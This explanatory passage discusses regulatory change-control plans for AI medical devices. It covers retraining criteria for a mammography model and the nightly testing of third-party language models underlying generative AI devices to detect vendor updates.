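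A plan for a mammography model might allow yearly retraining if sensitivity stays above 90% in every stratum, recalls rise by no more than 5%, and the new version misses no more than one in 100 of the cancers that the old one caught. The last condition matters because an average can hide losses, as it did with the two versions of Transpara. The manufacturer also needs fresh test cases periodically, or it will choose versions that happen to suit the old ones. Such a plan can't extend a device to a new intended use or make up for a lack of evidence that the original version was beneficial.

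Many generative AI devices run on a language model that belongs to another company, which may change it without the device manufacturer's agreement. In its paper, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could deal with this. Innolitics recommends negotiating a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and has proposed rerunning a standard test every night. With 500 test cases and an accuracy of 90%, the score has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, so a small change would be hard to detect by comparing scores from separate samples. Comparing answers to the same cases one by one is far more sensitive. If an update alters 1% of answers, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 will differ from the night before. This works only if the unchanged model gives the same answer every time. Otherwise the manufacturer first has to measure how much the model's answers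 vary from night to night.
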